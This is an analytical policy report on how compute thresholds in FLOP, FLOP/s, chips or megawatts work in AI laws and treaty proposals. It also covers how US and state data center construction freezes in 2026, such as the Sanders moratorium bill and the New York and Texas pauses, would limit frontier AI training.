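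Longer-range forecasts depend on plans that companies can change. Epoch AI expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site to open in March 2026, and it opened in April. Epoch AI also expected the whole site to be finished by September 2027, and in *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) it put the total at 3.3 GW. Microsoft has since replaced the later phases with a new design of nine buildings. The current estimate is 2,263 MW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW with cooling, in 2028.

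Estimates based on images have been much more accurate than company announcements. In January 2026, Elon Musk presented Colossus 2 as a gigawatt site with 550,000 GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Epoch AI found only 350 MW of cooling there, too little for that many GPUs even in winter. Epoch AI expected the site to reach a gigawatt by May, which was about right. In the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found an image from 18 days earlier that showed unfinished foundations. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

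SynMax tested this on a larger scale in *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*, using an industry list from September 2025 of 168 projects, with 11 GW due by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW arrived on time. For 12 of the projects, SynMax thought the builders could not finish by the reported opening date, and 11 of those missed it. SynMax sells these forecasts, and half the capacity on the list was late anyway, but 11 out of 12 is well above that rate. Another 5.3 GW came online from sites not on the list, so the total for the period was close to the 11 GW forecast even though the list was wrong about many individual sites.

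*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) disputes the claim that half of the American capacity planned for 2026 was late or canceled, arguing that it counted speculative announcements as real projects. SemiAnalysis, where the three work, tracks individual sites through filings and images. Over six months, its forecast for the data centers that the biggest cloud companies build for themselves in North America changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for the ones they rent changed by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, and a stable forecast isn't necessarily correct. Its argument does fit SynMax's results, though. Announced dates are unreliable, but a project with a building under construction and equipment on order is likely to be finished.

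Some delays have causes that don't show up in images of the site. Stargate New Mexico, which Epoch AI expects to have 1,750 MW of IT power in 2028, depends on gas from an unbuilt pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land in March 2026, and federal regulators opened a full review in May. From those records, Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that the site won't have power until 2029, while Oracle was telling investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027.

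The most serious gap in the warning is that existing capacity can change hands. When Anthropic took over Colossus 1, it gained enough chips to perform about 1.4×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, more than GPT-6 Astra needed. Observers watching for new construction would have missed this, because the site had been running for almost two years.

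## Choosing the unit and level of a legal threshold

Rules on AI training usually apply only above a certain size, so that they do not cover ordinary software. Whoever writes the rule must choose a unit for that size (FLOP, FLOP/s, chips or megawatts) and then a number. The unit affects who can check compliance and how early. The number determines which developers the rule covers, and any number goes out of date as chips and methods improve.

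### What each unit measures

| Unit | What it measures | Who can check it | When the figure exists | Effect of better chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Size of one run | The developer, or a regulator with its logs | Planned before training, final afterwards | None |
| FLOP/s | Speed of a cluster | Owner, chip seller, inspectors | When the owner orders the chips | The limit gets cheaper to reach |
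| Chips | Stock of hardware | Owner, chip seller, inspectors, customs officers | On delivery | Each chip does about 1.6 times as much every year |
| Megawatts | What a site can power | Utility, permit office, anyone with satellite images | Months or years before the site opens | Each megawatt does 26–40% more every year |

Better training methods weaken all four units, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less of everything.

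Training FLOP is the unit most closely linked to what a model can do, but only the developer knows the exact total. Outsiders' estimates can be wrong by a factor of three even when they are fairly confident. Regulators also have to accept some error, and European Commission guidelines from 2025 let developers calculate the total from the number of chips, training time, peak speed and utilization if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

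A FLOP limit also needs to define which compute counts. California's law on frontier AI counts any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning done after the initial training run. Distillation is harder to account for, because most of the compute behind a distilled model went into training the larger model it learned from.

A limit in FLOP/s has to specify the number format. A cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s could mean 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, 50,000 in 8-bit, or 25,000 if the owner uses Nvidia's 8-bit figure with sparsity. The rule also has to define a cluster, since a developer can join several sites with fast links.

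Counting chips is simple for an inspector but treats a slow chip like a fast one. Treaty drafts therefore tend to count H100-equivalents, which amounts to a limit in FLOP/s.

Megawatts are the easiest unit for outsiders to observe but the least precise guide to training. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, 50 MW provides about 40% of the compute that GB200 servers would get from the same power.

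### Laws and bills

The table lists the main American and European thresholds. For thresholds set in FLOP, the power column shows how much power a 100-day training run of that size would need under the reference conversion.

| Rule | Threshold | Facility power | Main aim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | 2 MW | AI risk | In force |
| California's frontier AI law | 10^26 FLOP | 20 MW | AI risk | In force |
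| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP for runs | 20 MW | AI risk | Revoked |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^20 FLOP/s for clusters | 54 MW | AI risk | Revoked |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 FLOP | 20 MW | AI risk | Bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 FLOP | 2 MW | AI risk | Bill |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act | 50 MW | 50 MW | Pollution and resource use | Bill |
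| Ratepayer Protection Act | 100 MW | 100 MW | Electricity bills | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate |

The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk". Its developer has the strictest duties, including incident reporting and cooperation with the EU's AI Office, according to Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

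California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all developers of such models must report serious safety incidents to the state.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations and about any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second. It defined a cluster as machines in one data center connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

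Two bills in Congress also set their thresholds in FLOP. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 Senate bill that would require developers to put models above 10^26 operations through tests run by the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department had staff and clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines by what a system can do.

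Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems. But the threshold is low enough that a developer could reach it in 100 days with about 750 GPUs in GB200 servers, or roughly ten racks.

The two bills with thresholds in megawatts address data centers' environmental effects and grid costs, not the capability of AI models. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026) would require operators of AI data centers above 50 MW to report their environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. The Ratepayer Protection Act would direct state regulators to consider making data centers above 100 MW pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. The House passed it 417 to 3 in September 2026, but Senate Democrats blocked it, according to Broadband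 Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

All four bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce the superintelligence bill in the new Congress.

By coincidence, the environmental bill's 50 MW threshold would cover almost the same sites as the revoked order's threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s. A 50 MW site can run about 18,500 GPUs in GB200 servers, with a combined peak speed of 9×10^19 FLOP/s. The overlap won't last if chip efficiency keeps growing 26–40% a year, because a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s will then need only 10–17 MW in five years instead of 54 MW.

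### Whether the treaty caps agree with each other

Researchers and campaigners have also drafted international agreements to restrict AI training, some with much stricter limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of these proposals and found that four set numerical limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) would both prohibit runs above 10^27 FLOP and require a license above 10^25. They would also cap computing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s respectively.

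The strictest limits come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, et al., 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. A standard server with eight B200 GPUs has about 20 H100-equivalents, so it would exceed that limit.

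A proposal that limits both the size of a run and the speed of the hardware can be tested for consistency. The question is how long a cluster at the speed limit would take to reach the FLOP limit:

days = FLOP limit ÷ (FLOP/s limit × utilization × 86,400)

The two limits are about equally strict if the answer is close to the length of a real training run, but the speed limit is much stricter if the answer is many years. The table assumes 30% utilization and GB200 servers.

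| Proposal | FLOP limit | Speed limit (FLOP/s) | Power at that speed | Time to reach the FLOP limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, reporting | 10^26 | 10^20 | 54 MW | 39 days |
| Aguirre, ban | 10^27 | 10^20 | 54 MW | 13 months |
| Aguirre, license | 10^25 | 10^18 | 540 kW | 13 months |
| Miotti and colleagues, ban | 10^27 | 10^19 | 5.4 MW | 10.6 years |
| Miotti and colleagues, license | 10^25 | 10^17 | 54 kW | 10.6 years |
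| Scher and colleagues, ban | 10^24 | 3.2×10^16 (16 H100s) | 17 kW | 3.3 years |
| Scher and colleagues, approval | 10^22 | 3.2×10^16 (16 H100s) | 17 kW | 12 days |

Aguirre's two caps agree fairly well. In a year, a cluster at the speed cap would perform

10^20 × 0.30 × 3.15×10^7 ≈ 9.5×10^26 FLOP

which is almost exactly the 10^27 cap. In a 100-day run, the cluster would reach only a quarter of it, so the speed cap is stricter for runs of ordinary length. The agreement depends on utilization. At the 17–55% that Epoch AI found among notable models, the cluster would need between 7 and 22 months. A speed cap also limits how fast a developer can run a finished model, so Aguirre may not have chosen the numbers to match.

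*A Narrow Path* caps training runs at 10^27 FLOP and single clusters at 10^19 FLOP/s, and the cluster cap is much stricter. At about 30% utilization, a cluster at the cap would need more than a decade to reach 10^27 FLOP, longer than anyone would keep the chips. In 100 days it could perform about 2.6×10^25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 took in 2023, so this is the effective limit for a developer with one cluster. The FLOP cap is still useful because a developer could link ten such clusters and reach 10^27 FLOP in about a year. The large gap between the caps also gives inspectors plenty of time to notice a run that is heading for 10^27 FLOP.

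The 16-chip limit of Scher and colleagues supports their ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but not their rule that runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval. Sixteen H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but they could pass 10^22 in less than two weeks. One GPU from a GB200 server could do so in 11 weeks. A developer could therefore carry out a run that needs approval on unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues also propose a limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model, and 16 H100s could reach that limit in four months.

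Companies already have hardware far faster than any of these speed caps allow. The eight buildings of Stargate Abilene together have 20 times the speed Aguirre would allow and 200 times the cap of Miotti and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra used almost 10^27 FLOP in training, just under the FLOP cap that both proposals share, but OpenAI trained it on hardware with five times the speed Aguirre would allow.

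### Where to set the level

Lawmakers have to decide whether a compute threshold is meant to cover only the largest models or any model with dangerous capabilities, because that determines how it should change over time. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold for the largest models has to rise. The compute needed for any given capability falls as methods improve, so a threshold for dangerous capabilities has to come down. If methods improve threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two years. If they improve sixfold a year, that drop will take about 15 months.

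The EU's threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP while training runs have grown. In 2023, that was about half the compute of GPT-4, the largest model with a good compute estimate at the time. It is now about 1% of GPT-6 Astra's. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, a company could rent enough H100s for a 10^25 FLOP run for about $11 million. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

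France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supports revising it and letting companies argue that their model should be exempt. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Its internal priorities for 2026 included a review, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), but by April it had not committed to a change.

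Raising the threshold to California's 10^26 would exempt most of those models, along with some very capable ones. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models would fall below it if California counted their compute the way Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish did. Even the EU's threshold is too high to catch every model of interest. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took about 4×10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5×10^24.

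Scher and colleagues set their ban below both of these models. They argue that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and that setting the number too high could be disastrous. They also expect that models trained at 10^24 FLOP will be much more capable by the time any treaty takes effect. This argument is reasonable if the worst outcome is human extinction, but the drawbacks are serious. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would lose useful AI. University research groups would also often need permission for their experiments, because the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP is only about twice what OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019.

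How low the threshold can be therefore depends on what the law requires of developers above it. Reporting costs a small company little, so a reporting rule can start at 10^25 FLOP or lower, even though it would cover many harmless models. A ban at the same level, like the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, would stop dozens of developers who are far from building superintelligence.

Lawmakers can also combine a compute threshold with other criteria. The Sanders and Casar bill would prohibit systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design biological weapons. Tests for such abilities address the danger directly, but they require a model that is at least partly trained. Regulators can apply a compute threshold before training starts and use it to decide which models to test.

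Updating the number regularly also helps. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let its parties change the thresholds after it takes effect. California's law requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027, though the legislature would have to adopt them. Congress can change a number written into a federal statute only by passing another statute.

### Megawatts for reporting, FLOP for duties

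A government could use both units, setting a megawatt threshold for which sites must report and a FLOP threshold for which training runs carry duties such as safety tests. The regulator would learn about a site during construction, from its permits or its utility. It could work out from the site's power whether the chips could perform a run above the FLOP threshold, and then ask the companies using them for their training logs. With a FLOP threshold alone, it would have to trust developers to declare their own runs.

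The environmental bill already contains much of the reporting half. Operators would have to report their electricity capacity, their PUE and their "performance per watt", and these three figures are enough to calculate the speed of a site. For a 50 MW site with GB200 servers and a PUE of 1.25:

50 MW ÷ 1.25 = 40 MW of IT power

40 MW × 2.4×10^12 FLOP/s per watt ≈ 10^20 FLOP/s

The bill leaves the definition of performance per watt to the agency. The public might never see the figure, because the bill exempts confidential business information from publication.

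A reporting threshold set in megawatts has to be low enough to cover any site that could exceed the FLOP threshold. A 50 MW site can perform 2.5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, so if only sites of 50 MW or more have to report, a smaller site could pass California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP without reporting. A 20 MW site can perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and 20 MW is also the size at which the proposed Data Center Moratorium Act would define an AI data center. A developer willing to train for 300 days would need only 7 MW.

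A threshold of 10 or 20 MW looks manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, though the true number was probably higher and has surely grown since. They also estimate that satellite images reliably reveal sites down to about 10 MW, so outsiders could spot many operators who fail to report. The 2023 estimate for data centers above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000, and most of these have nothing to do with training AI.

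One objection to the combination is that a company could build sites of 19 MW and link them. The environmental bill partly addresses this by counting "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" as one data center, but it doesn't specify whether a fiber link between sites in two states is a connection. Adding up all the power that one company owns or rents would close this gap more reliably.

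Annual reports would also be too infrequent. A 100-day run can start and finish between reports, and the company using a site can change suddenly, as happened when Anthropic took over Colossus 1. Operators would need to report before a site opens and again whenever its main user changes. The environmental bill requires reports only from the operator and does not require it to name its customers.

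As chips improve, the megawatt threshold would also have to fall by a factor of three to five every five years to keep matching a fixed FLOP threshold. Lawmakers who set it to protect electricity customers have no reason to lower it for that reason. An AI regulator would therefore probably need its own reporting rule, even if it required much the same data as the environmental one.

Reporting by site misses capable models trained with very little power. A run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would need about 0.8 MW for 100 days on GB200 servers. A megawatt threshold low enough to include it would also cover thousands of ordinary data centers.

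## Restricting data center construction or power to slow training

A government that doesn't trust developers to declare their training runs can limit the buildings and electricity they train with. In 2026, American lawmakers and governors proposed or ordered several freezes on data center construction or power. Most are meant to protect electricity customers and water supplies, and only some mention AI safety, but any freeze that lasts long enough also limits training.

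### Where a government can step in

A new data center normally needs a building permit, a grid connection, and an air permit for its generators. A running site needs continued power and often needs permission to expand. A government can intervene at each of these points, and the effects depend on which it chooses.

| Point of control | What it fixes | How a developer can still grow |
|---|---|---|
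| Building permits | Neither megawatts nor chips | Add power and chips at existing sites, or build in another county |
| Grid connections | Megawatts from the grid | Generate power on site |
| Generator permits | Megawatts generated on site | Use the grid |
| Upgrades of existing sites | Chips if the rule covers servers, otherwise megawatts | Train for longer or improve methods |
| Power supply to running sites | Megawatts | Install more efficient chips |

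Limiting grid connections works only if the government also limits on-site generators. Colossus 2 grew to around a gigawatt on gas turbines while its large grid connection was still a plan, so a freeze on new grid connections wouldn't have stopped it.

Of the five, only cutting the power supply can reduce training below its present level. To keep a 1 GW site from performing more than 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, a government would have to limit it to about 200 MW. Texas already has a legal means for temporary cuts, a 2025 law that makes large new users accept disconnection in a grid emergency (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). None of the 2026 proposals or orders cuts power to sites already running.

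### The Data Center Moratorium Act

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the broadest freeze in S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Three months later, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced H.R. 9442 (2026), a House bill with the same title and matching operative sections.

Under the bill, a site is an AI data center if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. A site also counts if its rated capacity or peak load is above 20 MW and it has either liquid cooling for the hardware or racks that can each draw 20 kW or more. A 10 MW site could therefore count if a regulator decided that it trains models at scale, and a 30 MW weather-forecasting center with liquid cooling would count even if it did no AI work.

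At 20 MW, a site with GB200 servers can just reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The rack condition would cover nearly all new Nvidia hardware, since a GB200 rack draws 132 kW. An older H100 server draws at most 10.2 kW, so the owner of an air-cooled building could install 100,000 H100s without meeting the rack condition by putting one server in each rack. The building would need a lot of floor space, and a regulator could still apply the "at scale" test.

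The bill counts sites together if they are adjacent "or otherwise connected", but only if the same company, or companies under common control, own or operate them. A developer could rent servers from ten unrelated cloud companies, each with a 19 MW site, and have enough power for almost 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The "at scale" test would be the only obstacle.

The bill would ban construction and upgrades of AI data centers from the day it became law. Work would have to stop on half-finished sites, including the later phases of New Carlisle and Fairwater Wisconsin. Data centers already running could still be used for training.

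Whether their owners could install new chips depends on the meaning of "upgrading", which the bill also leaves undefined. Its definition of a data center includes equipment "such as server racks", so replacing old racks with new ones would probably count as an upgrade. If so, the bill would freeze the number and type of chips. If a court decided that the word covers only buildings and electrical equipment, the bill would freeze power capacity instead.

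The freeze has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. Those laws would have to

- make the federal government review and approve AI products before their release;
- prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public;
- ensure that new data centers don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, get no subsidies, create union jobs and have the consent of the communities around them.

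None of these conditions limits the size of a training run. Once Congress met them, companies could build as much as before. The review of products would also miss a model that a company used only internally, for example to write code or do research.

Under the bill, the Energy Department would have to publish a report on every AI data center each quarter. The reports would cover energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs, but the list doesn't include chips. The department could inspect sites, demand documents and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fines.

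The bill would also require the Commerce Department to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers or large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws. This is much broader than current export controls, which are aimed mainly at China. No country appears to have laws that meet all the bill's requirements, so the ban would initially cover allies too. It would also outlast the construction freeze, since it depends on other countries' laws and has no end date.

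### The bill's chances in Congress

Sanders introduced S. 4214 on March 25, 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The House bill was introduced on June 24 with nine cosponsors, according to U.S. House of Representatives records, and went to the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees. In March, AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) said the moratorium was unlikely to advance in either chamber. In July, Siegel and Portuondo's *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that the House committee was about to vote on data center energy bills and that a moratorium wasn't under consideration.

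The November elections improved the bill's prospects. Democrats won both chambers, and on November 17 several current and incoming House members urged Congress to pass it, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Frank Pallone, who may be the next chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had already threatened a national moratorium if his party won the House. But both bills lapse in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centers, could veto whatever passed.

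### New York's pause

New York became the first state to order a statewide freeze on permits for large data centers when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, 2026. As Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) explains, the order stops the state's environment department from issuing discretionary permits for any data center that can use 50 MW or more. It exempts sites that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education, among other uses. The order has no deadline, although Hochul has described it as a one-year pause. It runs until another state agency finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities.

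New York's order covers expansions as well as new sites, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). It allows projects that need only local permits, and owners can still replace chips if that requires no new state permit. So it holds most large sites in the state to their current power capacity without directly limiting their chips.

Nearly 12 GW of data center projects were waiting for a grid connection in New York in May, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). If developers built all of them, which is unlikely, the projects could power about 4.4 million GB200 GPUs. AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) reports that the largest AI companies haven't chosen New York for their biggest sites. The state's pause on data center permits therefore does little to limit the largest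 training runs.

The state legislature passed a stricter bill in June that would impose a one-year moratorium on state permits for data centers of 20 MW or more. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reported on November 23 that Hochul had not yet acted on the moratorium bill. She has until the end of the year. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers her order to the bill.

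### Texas's two pauses

Texas matters more to training because it has Stargate Abilene and many planned sites. In a letter of August 3, Governor Greg Abbott (2026) told the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, to audit all data centers seeking connections before approving any more. The letter gives no minimum size, but the same day ERCOT paused approvals to switch on data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. It also stopped its first group study of large users.

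Abbott added a second pause, on environmental permits, on September 21. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reported that ERCOT expected to finish its audit by December. The permit agency started issuing permits again on November 16, before the audit was complete, and one of the first went to a $24 billion SpaceX project. Some news reports then said that Texas had lifted its freeze, but the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reported no public sign as of November 28 that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's reports are due on December 10, and the regulator will discuss them a week later.

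The grid pause has large gaps. It doesn't apply in areas outside ERCOT's grid, such as El Paso, or to projects that bring their own power, Jacobs notes in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. Developers with gas turbines could proceed, at least when the environmental agency was issuing permits. Environmental groups found in October that some data center permits were still going through despite the pause on permits, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

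Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings at Abilene opened around November 1, which was during the grid pause. The estimate could still be right, because the buildings may already have had approval or may run on the site's own gas plant. But the pause is another reason to treat their 206 MW as unconfirmed.

The research firm BNEF estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). At 2.7 kW of facility power per GPU, that is enough for 18 million GB200 GPUs, about three times the number of AI chips Nvidia will ship worldwide this year. Most of those sites couldn't have been filled with chips for years anyway, so the pause delays much less training than 49.8 GW suggests. The whole queue is 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand, and the regulator's chairman expects that much of it will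 never appear.

Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19 and has promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passes new laws. She could tighten the Texas freeze.

| Measure | Sites covered | Compute of a site at the threshold, 100 days | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Above 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling, or any site doing AI "at scale" | 10^26 FLOP | In committee |
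| New York legislature's bill | 20 MW and up | 10^26 FLOP | Awaiting the governor |
| New York's executive order | 50 MW and up | 2.5×10^26 FLOP | In force |
| Texas grid pause | 75 MW and up | 3.8×10^26 FLOP | No public sign of an end |

### What a freeze changes on its first day

A construction freeze stops growth but doesn't affect chips already running. If Congress passed a national freeze tomorrow, Abilene could still perform about 5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, and Colossus 2, at its latest estimated size, could perform nearly 8×10^27. On the first day of the freeze, companies could therefore start training models with five to eight times the compute of GPT-6 Astra.

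The largest training runs would use up a fivefold margin in about 13 months if they grew at their historical rate of 4.2 times a year. At the slower pace between Grok 3 and Astra (2.5 times in 19 months), they would take almost three years. OpenAI's next model could also use up the margin if it is trained on the 400,000 GPUs that Jensen Huang expects. In that case, a freeze that started now would limit the run after that one.

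Longer runs and higher utilization could raise the limit on a site's training compute up to 4.4-fold, but the site could then do little else for most of a year.

How soon a freeze reduces capacity also depends on which stage of a project it blocks. A site under construction today may open in a few months, so a ban on continued construction, like the one in Sanders's bill, would cut the capacity expected for 2027. A pause on new permits works more slowly, because an owner may apply nearly two years before a building opens, as at New Carlisle. If New York's pause ends after a year, it will mostly have delayed sites that would have opened in 2028 or later.

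### With and without new chips

The largest planned site for 2028, Fairwater Wisconsin, would have 2.2 times the IT power of New Carlisle, the largest site now operating. Chips should also become 1.6 to 2 times as efficient over the next two years. The table starts from a site that can perform 5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days today and shows what the largest single site could do in 2028.

| Rule | More power | Better chips | FLOP in 100 days |
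|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 2.2 times | 1.6–2 times | 1.8–2.2×10^28 |
| Freeze that allows new chips | none | 1.6–2 times | 0.8–1×10^28 |
| Freeze that bars new chips | none | none | 5×10^27 |

After two years, a freeze on data center construction or power that still allows new chips would leave the largest site with roughly half the compute it would otherwise have. Barring new chips as well would nearly halve that again. The effect of barring chips grows with time, because better chips alone would give a site 3 to 5 times as much compute after five years.

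A freeze restricts a company more when it covers all of the company's sites. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the freeze lets companies replace old chips, computing power in existing buildings could grow only 26–40% a year, leaving no room for many of the new chips. Chipmakers would then press hard for permission to sell them abroad.

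Barring new chips is harder to enforce. An owner can replace every rack without any change visible from outside, so a government would have to send inspectors or track deliveries. It would also have to distinguish repairs from upgrades, since broken GPUs need replacing and Nvidia will eventually stop making the old ones.

### Whether a freeze buys time for safety rules

In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office calls the bill a "reasonable pause to the development of AI." Sanders wants time, arguing that Congress is far behind in understanding the technology. Companies are planning 2 GW sites, and writing safety rules before those sites run is easier than restricting them afterwards.

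The main objection is that methods would keep improving, so a site that can't grow could still train better models every year. The two models of progress described earlier give a rough estimate of the delay. If methods improve regardless of compute, capability under fixed power would still advance at about 64% of its usual pace, so a year of binding limits would delay it by about four months. If progress follows compute closely, the delay would be nearly ten months. If new chips were also barred, the delay would be between five and twelve months.

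These delays start only when the freeze limits what companies want to do, which is probably a year away for the largest training runs. The freeze would probably slow research sooner, because companies use most of their research compute for experiments, which compete with customers for a fixed number of chips.

A freeze of a year or two could therefore delay AI progress by some months, but the delay is useful only if Congress acts during it. Sanders's bill does little to help Congress do so, since its conditions concern products, jobs and local effects. A freeze meant to gain time for safety would do more if ending it required a rule on training itself, such as tests for runs above some number of FLOP.

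### Local harm and bargaining power

Many supporters care more about how data centers affect nearby communities than about training. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine says that they raise energy costs, strain the grid and pollute air and water. *Congress*, Food & Water Watch's campaign letter supporting the bill, warns that AI in the United States could use enough electricity for more than 28 million households. The average American household draws about 1.2 kW, so this is around 34 GW. EPRI's forecast of somewhat more than 50 GW of AI data centers in 2030, running at 60–80% of capacity, gives a similar figure, so the warning is plausible for the end of the decade if construction continues.

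A construction freeze addresses this harm more directly than it slows training, because neighbors complain about the power plants, pumps and generators themselves. But freezing only grid connections can make the local harm worse by pushing developers towards gas turbines on site.

Communities also gain from data centers. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a moratorium because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill. In Abilene, sales tax revenue through May was 34% higher than a year earlier, according to Kern, and Oracle says the city will collect about $30 million a year from the project. Rents there are up nearly 50%, and estimates of permanent jobs range from about 100 to Oracle's 1,000.

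Pallone uses the threat of a construction freeze to push for rules. *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) summarizes his position as guardrails or a halt to construction. For a company with chips waiting, a year's delay at a 1 GW site would cost around $7.8 billion in lost GPU time, at $2.40 per GPU-hour.

Texas offers good evidence that the threat works. Before the pause, the regulator asked 377 data center companies about their water and power use, and 28 answered. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that after Abbott made connections depend on the audit, 95% of projects answered a survey with more than 250 questions. The two groups aren't identical, but the difference is far too large for that to explain. The leverage has limits, though. Only six projects agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers, which was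 voluntary.

Sanders's bill would use this leverage less effectively. In Texas, a company can satisfy the regulator by answering questions, but under the bill no company could get its own site approved, because only Congress could end the freeze. Companies would have a strong reason to lobby for the required laws, but they could lobby to repeal the freeze instead.

### Relocation abroad and gains for China

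Opponents argue that developers would build elsewhere. This is true of state freezes in the United States. Colossus 2 already draws its power from turbines across a state line, and a developer that can't build in New York can go to Pennsylvania or Ohio. At least 15 other states are considering a pause, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026), but a developer needs only a few willing states.

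Moving abroad is slower, since a gigawatt site takes at least a year to build and Europe also has long waits for grid connections. A company facing a one-year pause would do better to wait. If the freeze looked permanent, moving would become worthwhile, especially to countries with spare power and quick permits, such as the Gulf states.

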